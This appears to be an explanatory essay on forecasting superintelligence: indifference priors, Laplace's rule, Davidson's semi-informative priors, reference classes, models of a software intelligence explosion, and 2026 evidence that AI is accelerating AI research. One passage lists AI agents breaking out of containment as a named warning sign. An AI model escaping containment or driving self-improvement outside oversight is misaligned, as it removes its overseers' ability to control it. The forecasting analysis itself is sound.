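The principle of indifference is the rule that a person with no reason to favour any of several alternatives should give them all the same probability. If she knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors, she should give each door a probability of 1/3. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle, though he was a critic of it.

Someone who gives every alternative the same probability will get different answers for superintelligence depending on how she lists the alternatives. If she lists only that it will exist by 2100 or that it won't, the probability is 1/2. If she lists arrival before 2050, arrival between 2050 and 2100, and no arrival by 2100, the probability is 2/3, because two of the three alternatives include arrival by 2100. If she instead keeps arrival as one alternative and splits failure into three (superintelligence is impossible,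 people decide against it, or they run out of time), the probability is 1/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes Terrence Fine's objection that someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions.

Looking for the most natural list doesn't always help. The encyclopedia gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the next cube has a 1/2 chance of having sides under half a foot. Those cubes have faces under a quarter of a square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8.

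The starting probability in a forecast about AI can depend on which possibilities the forecaster treats as equally likely. Suppose someone knows only that training a superintelligence would take between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. The chance that 10³¹ operations would be enough is about 1 in 100,000 if she treats every number in that range as equally likely, but 1 in 2 if she treats every exponent from 26 to 36 as equally likely.

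The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to defend the principle of indifference by requiring that equivalent problems get the same answer, which in some cases leaves only one possible answer. Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that this attempt fails and that the paradox still refutes the principle as a general rule. The principle remains reasonable for dice and doors, where people agree on what the alternatives are, but they don't agree on the alternatives for superintelligence.

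Some critics would rather give a range of probabilities than a single one. That is more honest, but a range from 0 to 1 is useless because no evidence can narrow it. Even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 leaves a credence of 0 at 0 and a credence of 1 at 1. Evidence can change a range from 0.1 to 0.9. For example, a likelihood ratio of 3 moves it to between 0.25 and 0.96. But a critic who starts with this range needs a reason other than ignorance for leaving out the extremes.

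### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to an unknown chance. Suppose that every trial of some kind has the same chance of success, and that a person starts out thinking every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Laplace's rule tells her what to expect after a run of failures. It can be derived by imagining balls that land at random on a line from 0 to 1:

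1. The first ball marks the unknown chance of success. If it lands at 0.3, each trial has a 0.3 chance.
2. Every later ball is a trial, and it succeeds if it lands to the left of the first ball. If the first ball is at 0.3, this happens 30 per cent of the time, as it should.
3. After n failures, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1 balls.
4. The next ball is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the order from left to right. Only the leftmost place is a success, so the chance of success is 1/(n + 2).

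Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another success after n in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun would not rise the next day. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the rule also gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old an 81/82 chance. The rule is meant for someone who knows only the length of the run, but we also know that the risk of dying rises in old age.

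AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year from then to 2026 counts as a failed trial, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next year is 1/72. The chance that the next ten years all fail is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12 per cent.

This figure is hard to defend, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success. In 1956, the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of success within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99 per cent. That choice hardly matters now, since counting in months raises the forecast for the next ten years only from 12.3 to 12.5 per cent. But a forecast that was far too optimistic in 1956 will still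 be too optimistic after 70 failures, unless those failures are enough to outweigh the starting probability.

The rule also assigns zero probability to an event never happening. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) shows that under Laplace's assumption, the probability that an unbroken run will continue shrinks towards zero as more trials are added, however long the run has already lasted. For AI, the chance of continued failure falls to 1 per cent after about 7,000 more years. The rule is therefore the wrong starting point for anyone who suspects that superintelligence is impossible, because it excludes that view.

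*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains how Haldane, a biologist, amended Laplace's rule by giving a separate probability to there never being an exception. Suppose a person starts with a probability of 1/2 that AI will never succeed and spreads the other half evenly over the possible yearly chances of success, as Laplace would. After 70 years without success, her probability for "never" is 71/72, and her probability of success within the next ten years is 1/72 × 10/81, or about 0.17 per cent. Laplace's rule gives about 12 per cent, which is 72 times as high, although both methods are supposed to represent ignorance.

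Haldane's version is so pessimistic because it still gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success if success is possible at all. Seventy failures would then be very unlikely unless AI were impossible. *A Natural Law of Succession* notes that even the staunchest Bayesians warn against using Laplace's rule.

### Lower first-trial probabilities

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but replaces the first-trial probability of 1/2. If the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, the simplest version of the method gives a chance of 1/(N + n) after n failures. This is like imagining one success and N − 1 failures before the real trials began. It also implies a 50 per cent chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. If each trial is one year, choosing a first-trial probability of 1/300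 therefore means guessing that the project had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

After 70 failures, this gives:

| First-trial probability | Chance in the next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |

With the lower values, 70 years of failure make little difference. A person who began at 1/300 has only come down to 1/370, because she never expected quick success. A very low forecast today therefore has to come mostly from a low starting point or other evidence, not from AI researchers' decades of failure.

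These calculations work the same way whatever researchers have failed to build. Laplace's rule gives the same 12 per cent for human-level AI, superintelligence, and a machine that learns all of mathematics in an afternoon. Those estimates can't all be right unless the three would arrive together. It makes more sense to apply the method to human-level AI, which researchers have been trying to build since 1956, and then estimate how likely superintelligence is to follow. If human-level AI has a 2.6 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and its arrival would give superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the same period, then superintelligence has a 1.3 per cent chance of arriving within ten years.

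The definition of a trial matters just as much. Suppose the total number of years researchers have spent on AI grows by 11 per cent a year, making it 2.8 times as large in ten years. If each researcher-year is a trial, nearly two-thirds of all the trials up to 2036 are still to come, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 65 per cent instead of 12.

Davidson rejects that way of counting because, if the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, someone who used it would be just as hopeful about the next year even after a million years of failure. He instead counts each 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years as a trial, so going from 100 to 101 is as likely to succeed as going from 100,000 to 101,000. By this measure, a field that grows by 11 per cent a year has about 2.5 times as many trials each year as a typical field, which he assumes grows by 4.3 per cent. With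 1/300 as the yearly starting probability for a typical field, the chance of success by 2036 rises from 2.6 to about 5 per cent.

### How Davidson chose his numbers

Davidson calls his priors "semi-informative" because they use a little general knowledge about how long ambitious projects take, but no knowledge of how AI works. He imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956. Each year she learns how much effort and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

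To choose the first-trial probability, he looked at four reference classes, which are sets of past cases from which to take a base rate:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
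| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, he lists 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his cautious estimate is lower than it suggests, at a 25 per cent chance of AGI within the first century of research. The class of technologies under development in 2020 helps show when an estimate is too optimistic. If ten fields are each pursuing a revolutionary technology and all get a high probability, the method predicts more revolutions per decade than anyone should expect.

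Davidson thinks all four arguments are fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He says someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. He also says the first class, which he relies on most, suits superintelligence less well than AGI.

With a starting probability of 1/300, his 2021 forecast for AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent if trials are years, 8 per cent if they are increases in researcher-years, and 15 per cent if they are increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system. The last figure is higher partly because computing was getting cheaper while companies spent more on it, and partly because he gave half the weight to starting the count much later, when machines first had about as much computing power as a brain. He then combined the forecasts, giving each way of counting a weight of 30 per cent and the possibility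 that AGI is impossible 10 per cent, and adjusted these weights for the failures so far. The result was 8 per cent by 2036. Cautious choices throughout gave 1 per cent, and aggressive ones gave 18 per cent.

The count of failures could arguably start long before 1956, because people have wanted machines to do their work for thousands of years. When Davidson starts it in 5000 BC and counts every year equally, the forecast for 2036 drops to about 0.2 per cent. But a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technological progress than a year does now. When he weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 add only 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast is between 1 and 7 per cent.

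### What has happened since 2021

Davidson calculated that five more years without AGI, to the end of 2025, would lower his central forecast for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent. Spending has grown faster than his lower forecast assumed. In that forecast, the largest training run would cost 100 million dollars by 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. If trials are counted by computing power, many more have therefore already failed than the lower forecast allowed for, and many more may follow by 2036.

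The more important change is in the evidence that Davidson deliberately left out. His imaginary forecaster knows nothing about what AI systems can do, including their recent results in mathematics. Davidson meant the forecast as a starting point and accepted that it is less useful when other evidence is very informative. For example, it would be a poor way to predict the release of the next iPhone if the company had already announced the date. He also thought that AI systems in 2021 were so far from AGI that the forecast for the next few years should be lowered. That reason is much weaker in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for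 AGI.

A person who accepts a prior of 2.6 per cent for the next ten years, or odds of 10:369, should still multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio of everything AI has done. If that ratio were 20, for example, her new odds would be 200:369, or 35 per cent. Someone who started from Laplace's 12 per cent would reach 200:71, or 74 per cent. These results are far apart, so the starting probability still matters even when the evidence is fairly strong.

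### The reference class problem

Richard von Mises defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series of similar events, so he held that some questions about probability have no answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives his example of the probability that Germany will ever be at war with Liberia, for which there is no such series. The arrival of superintelligence is also a single event. People who think of probability as a degree of belief can still assign it a probability, but to base that probability on frequencies, they have to decide which other events the arrival of superintelligence resembles.

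Superintelligence resembles many kinds of past event, and its starting probability depends on which kind we compare it with. If we class it with technologies that scientists are trying to build, its probability for the next ten years might be Davidson's 2.6 per cent. We could also class it with the great transitions in the history of life, such as the first complex cells and the origin of language. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry counted eight of these in about 4 billion years, which makes the chance of one in any ten years about 1 in 50 million.

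AGI could also be like the accelerations in economic growth brought by farming and industry. Two accelerations in 10,000 years give a chance of 0.2 per cent per decade. Davidson also assumes two past transformations, but takes the chance of another in a given year to be proportional to that year's technological progress. That gives an upper limit of 1/130 a year for AGI, or about 7 per cent over ten years. The two calculations differ only in how they measure the time between the same events.

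The fair comparison for predictions of superintelligence is with all predictions that something would soon transform the world, including those that came true, such as Szilard's about nuclear energy. Sceptics often compare them only with failed prophecies, such as predictions of the Second Coming and Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. A class of failed prophecies has a success rate of zero by definition, so it can't show that the next prophecy will fail. The full class probably still has a poor record, but that is mostly evidence about how far to trust people who make such predictions, and only weak evidence about what machines can do.

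The best reference classes contain events that happen for the same sort of reason as the event in question. Evolution had no engineers, budgets or goals, so the rate of its great transitions is a poor guide to how fast a research field will succeed. Past research projects have more in common with AI, though few were as ambitious. A class must also include the cases that failed, and it needs enough cases to give a reliable rate, so a class of two accelerations is too small.

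Someone who can't choose between reference classes can average them, as Davidson does informally. If she gives equal weight to research projects, at 2.6 per cent, and prophecies, at 0.1 per cent, her average is about 1.35 per cent. Adding the class with a rate near zero only halves her forecast, because it has half the weight. To get down to one in a million, she would have to be almost certain that research projects are the wrong comparison.

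### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad applies the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to the intelligence explosion, not to superintelligence in general. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, and says that such a claim needs strong evidence before it deserves much credence. He thinks an intelligence explosion deserves low credence until its advocates do much more than show that it is physically possible, that nothing we know rules it out, or that a few considerations suggest it.

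With this definition, the maxim follows from Bayes' rule. A claim with prior odds of 1:999 needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach a credence of 0.5, while one with odds of 1:9 needs only 9. Strong evidence in this sense can be ordinary. The chance that a lottery will draw a particular six numbers out of 49 is about 1 in 14 million, yet people rightly believe a newspaper that prints the result. A mistaken newspaper could print any of millions of wrong combinations, so it would hardly ever print that one by accident. Weak pieces of evidence can also combine into strong evidence. Ten independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 1,024, enough to bring odds of 1:999 to about even.

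The disagreement is over whether the prior is low. Thorstad thinks it is because the growth rates are so unusual. Defenders of the explosion can reply that growth has been speeding up for most of human history. The world economy took many centuries to double when most people farmed, and now doubles in about 25 years. Davidson notes that many models based on this long record predict much faster growth during the twenty-first century. In some of them growth is hyperbolic, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before. If doublings took 400 years, then 200, then 100 and so on, infinitely many would fit into 800 years. Someone who expects growth to keep speeding up for a while longer is therefore not expecting anything unprecedented.

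This is a good reply to anyone who treats constant growth as the only normal kind, but it is not enough to make an intelligence explosion likely. Davidson also points out that output per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years. Thorstad cites a 1960 model of hyperbolic growth in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and there are now about 8 billion people. Faster economic growth is also not the same as more intelligent machines, though it would be surprising if the economy sped up enormously without them.

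Because of the reference class problem, someone who describes an intelligence explosion as "machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in 18 months" will give it a low prior, while someone who describes it as "the long acceleration continues" will give it a higher one. The first description is the better guide because it specifies the growth and timescale required, and past accelerations took generations. The historical record makes another acceleration of some kind fairly ordinary, but one on that timescale still needs strong evidence. Thorstad also doubts the growth rates for reasons related to how research works. These arguments don't make superintelligence by a slower route an extraordinary claim.

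### Who bears the burden of proof

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. In a criminal court, the burden of proof decides the verdict when the evidence is inconclusive, because the court has to reach one. A person forming a credence doesn't have to pick a side, so she can stay at 0.1 or 0.4 if the evidence is inconclusive. But, as Nielsen argued, she needs a reason for a credence of 0.01 as much as for one of 0.99.

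Sometimes a claim should start with a low probability because it is specific. The next ten years could go many ways, and few of them include an intelligence explosion, so "there will be no explosion by 2036" starts out more probable than its opposite. "There will never be a superintelligence" doesn't get this advantage, because it covers every future century and every method. It can be true only if superintelligence is impossible or if something always prevents it. The claims that an explosion will happen by 2036 and that superintelligence will never exist are both strong, and the claim that it will exist some day is weaker than either.

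Davidson's method also shows what people with confident views about the next ten years need to defend. Suppose someone thinks the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 0.1 per cent. If this comes from the first-trial probability alone, she must have started at about 1/10,000, which gives the project, as of 1956, an even chance of taking more than about 10,000 years. Otherwise she must now be about 96 per cent sure that human-level AI is impossible, or have evidence that it is a long way off. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent can't reach that figure from yearly trials alone, because even a first-trial probability close to 1 gives only about 12 per cent after 70 failures. If she starts from 2.6 per cent, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37.

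## What present AI systems and trends show about future ones

Someone who starts with a credence of a few per cent that superintelligence will arrive soon needs strong evidence before she should expect it. Nearly all the evidence people offer is about existing AI systems. Some of it is extrapolated trends, and some is single achievements, such as AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in 2016.

### When a trend is a guide to the future

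Extending a trend is reasonable if its cause is likely to stay the same, the quantity people measure is closely tied to the one they want to predict, and no known limit would stop the trend before the point they are predicting. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead because the orbits of the Earth and Moon meet these conditions. If a child has grown six centimetres a year since she was four, extending the trend would make her over two and a half metres tall at thirty. That prediction would be wrong because growth stops after puberty.

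The model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026 is a famous failure of this kind. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published it in 1960. It put the population at roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026:

| Year | Model (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
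| 2020 | 26 | 7.8 |

In 1975, the world's population was higher than the model had predicted. The model assumed that more people would produce more technology, which would support still more people. This stopped holding when richer, better-educated people had fewer children. The model also predicted an infinite population, which was already known to be impossible because the Earth can hold only so many people. Thorstad uses the case to show that fast growth today is not evidence that fast growth will last.

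The cause of past progress in AI is partly unclear. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on different combinations of public data and published training methods from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true inside the large AI companies, the trend depends on their continuing to find better data, and a forecast based on the supply of new ideas would rest on the wrong factor. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, less than a millionth of what the largest models of 2025 needed, so the result may not hold for those companies.

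Arguments from AI trends can also go wrong by measuring hardware instead of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

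The chess result, however, depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are built so that a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Neither description is enough to predict when a machine will far exceed people in practically every field.

### Thorstad's reasons to expect a slowdown

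Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish to catch go first, and each one after that takes longer. In the 1950s the United States approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on research. By the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only by putting far more people and money into research, because its productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

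Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. Thorstad allows a partial exception for the growing amount that human scientists have to learn before they can contribute anything new, since machines are much better at absorbing large amounts of knowledge.

Thorstad's other main objection is that bottlenecks limit how quickly AI can improve. If engineers can make nine-tenths of a computation as fast as they like but cannot speed up the rest, the whole computation will never run more than ten times faster. Improving AI likewise involves mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and he thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The transistors in the best chips are also already only about ten times as wide as an atom, which leaves little room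 to shrink them further.

These are good reasons to think that any process of improvement will slow down eventually, but much weaker reasons to think that it will slow down before machines far exceed people. A bottleneck that limited AI research to ten times its present speed would still allow ten years of research to produce what would take a century at today's pace.

Thorstad's criticism of the evidence for sustained growth is stronger. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as the design effort applied to AI divided by the difficulty of improving it, and listed ways in which the difficulty might stay low. For example, people who had emulated a brain could then simplify the emulation to make it run faster. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible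 but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. The argument needs a measurement of how quickly AI research gets harder compared with how quickly AI adds to the research effort.

### The returns to research

*Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, tries to supply one in reply to critics such as Thorstad. It separates a strong hypothesis, which requires the sustained, accelerating growth that Thorstad disputes, from a weak one. The weak hypothesis is only that there will be a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think the case for the weak hypothesis is considerably better, but they defend both.

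In many models, whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on a single parameter. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

**r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs**

An algorithm is twice as efficient if it achieves the same result with half the computing. If doubling the research inputs doubles efficiency, r is 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Then:

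1. The AI researchers find a more efficient algorithm.
2. The same chips can now run more AI researchers.
3. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find.

When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. When r is below 1, the difficulty grows faster and progress slows. In a simple version of the model, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and a workforce twice as large does it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

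| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 12 years |

A thousandfold gain in efficiency means a thousand times as much AI labour, not a thousandfold gain in intelligence. But the bottom row shows why the weak hypothesis is easier to defend. Growth in that row slows at every step, as Thorstad expects, but the same chips are still doing a thousand times as much work within 12 years.

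For Thorstad's own example, the formula gives an r of about 5. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. If research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen over that period, research effort must have risen by the same factor to keep the pace steady, which is just over four doublings. There was no explosion, because chips did not do the research and each new generation needed new factories. Still, the example shows that ideas in a field can become much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

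Estimates for software are lower and less certain. A draft of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper gave an r of 1.51 for linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under constraints, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.082 to 2.42. A reader who checked the underlying research pointed out that the lower end should be 0.82 and thought the central estimate was 1.077. Kirk-Giannini agreed about the interval and said he had meant to use a simpler calculation, which gives 1.66. All three central estimates are above 1, but the corrected interval extends below 1, and linear programming may be a poor guide to research on language models.

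Davidson has since explained why simple estimates of r tend to be too high. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and companies have been enlarging their runs every year, so part of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from the larger scale. An intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips would lack that gain. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match it, so efficiency seems to have improved by a factor of 3.3. When the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old ones need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, an improvement by a factor of 2.5.

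With those numbers, an estimate of 1.2 for r would fall to about 0.9, below the threshold. Davidson guesses that the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months. He asks them to publish the data that would show how large the correction is.

Critics also question the assumption that twice as many AI systems amount to twice as many researchers. Copies share the same blind spots, and science often advances through disagreement between people who think differently. Kirk-Giannini replies by imagining a company that copies a talented engineer called Ava. The copies bring no new backgrounds or ideas at first, but they could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring engineers has to accept less and less able ones. This argument is persuasive for the first few copies but less so for the millionth. If doubling the number of systems falls even slightly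 short of doubling the number of researchers, the difference matters because the estimates are so close to 1.

### Whether AI research is speeding up

If AI systems were already improving AI, progress should be getting faster. The research group Epoch AI looked for this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer. Testing the curves on unseen data guards well against mistaking noise for a trend, but it can't show whether the cause of the acceleration will persist.

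*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports on an investigation into the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and is 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration AI caused.

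Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figures to estimate how much AI must be helping. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas have been getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

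Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The calculation includes diminishing returns, so it answers Thorstad's complaint that forecasters ignore them. But the extrapolation depends on three doubtful assumptions: that AI assistance is causing the acceleration, that an index of test results measures what superintelligence requires, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments will not stop the acceleration.

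In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questions whether AI assistance caused the speed-up. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants with that. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If AI assistance had been a new cause on top of reasoning models, one might expect the industry's pace to have doubled twice, but each company's pace has doubled only once. Anthropic may have made the same change later. In that case its progress would now be faster but steady, and there would be no reason to expect it to accelerate further.

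In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson takes the METR report as real but limited evidence for an intelligence explosion. The feedback loop has three links: better AI adds research labour, labour adds to the total research effort, and effort produces better AI. The evidence for the first link is now much stronger than Davidson expected, but the evidence for the second has improved only slightly. Progress doubled although growth in training computing did not speed up, which counts against the view that extra labour is useless without extra chips. It does not count against the more moderate view that a shortage of chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion may or may not happen, which seems fair given that the report's main evidence is blacked out.

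A different kind of evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued that better prediction is the key to understanding the advance of AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

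The steep part of the curve covers less than a year at one company and may have an ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it applied two years of accumulated research to one model, then followed it with larger training runs. On this account, the company was working through a backlog, and the fast decline will end when it has caught up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, reports Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

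Loss is also only loosely tied to what AI systems can do. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model was far more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The opposite happened in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models departed from its trend but two broader indices of capability did not. METR's hypothesis is that this happened because models differ in how well they use a longer written answer, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

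Google DeepMind has made mixed statements about whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. On 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

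Both could be true, because the article uses the phrase for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and that help might only make up for research getting harder. Where the two conflict, the October report deserves more weight, because it rests on measurements and a company has less to gain by announcing that little has changed.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

People who argue from trends have a lot of freedom to choose the measure after seeing the data. They have less freedom when they rely on a sign that people named in advance, and for superintelligence the best-known signs of this kind were in mathematics.

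In September an OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It proved that a smoothly flowing fluid acted on by a smooth outside force can develop a point where the equations break down. The case without a force is still open. Aaronson reports that OpenAI used at least $15 million worth of computing, and that the proof built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. There is a dispute about how much the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also contributed. The dispute affects the value of the evidence as well as the credit, because the result shows less about machines if people did more of the work.

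The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each of which solved a well-known open problem. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, years before most forecasters expected one. Claude's explanation of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages.

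Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", and that if this happened, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of our problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, says that over the last thirty years people named this result as a warning sign more often than any other. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument that the methods behind the proof should work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is not yet good enough for weapons but could become so through the same process.

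Häggström similarly thinks that the best AI systems may within months be able to start a spiral of self-improvement. He reasons that mathematical ability has much in common with the skills that AI research requires, and that AI has also advanced very quickly in programming and computer security.

Naming the sign in advance matters because some of the thousands of open problems are bound to suit a machine. As Yudkowsky himself points out, we can't infer much from the 722 manuscripts about how AI would do on a problem picked at random unless we know how many others OpenAI tried. Before November, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but nobody chose the Riemann hypothesis after seeing which problems AI could solve.

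The test was still loose. People had also named other signs, including AI agents that break out of containment, and a longer list makes it more likely that something on it will happen. Sutherland meant his remark as a quip and gave no probability. People can also remember past predictions as more accurate than they were. Häggström had planned to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another case of someone naming the Riemann hypothesis, but when he looked it up, Alexander's example was P versus NP, which is still unsolved.

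### Moved goalposts

Aaronson calls it a "shell game" when sceptics dismiss a sign that has appeared and ask for another. As a test, he imagines sending the news of autumn 2026 back twenty years. He says his younger self would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of the singularity, and that nobody may now retract that answer.

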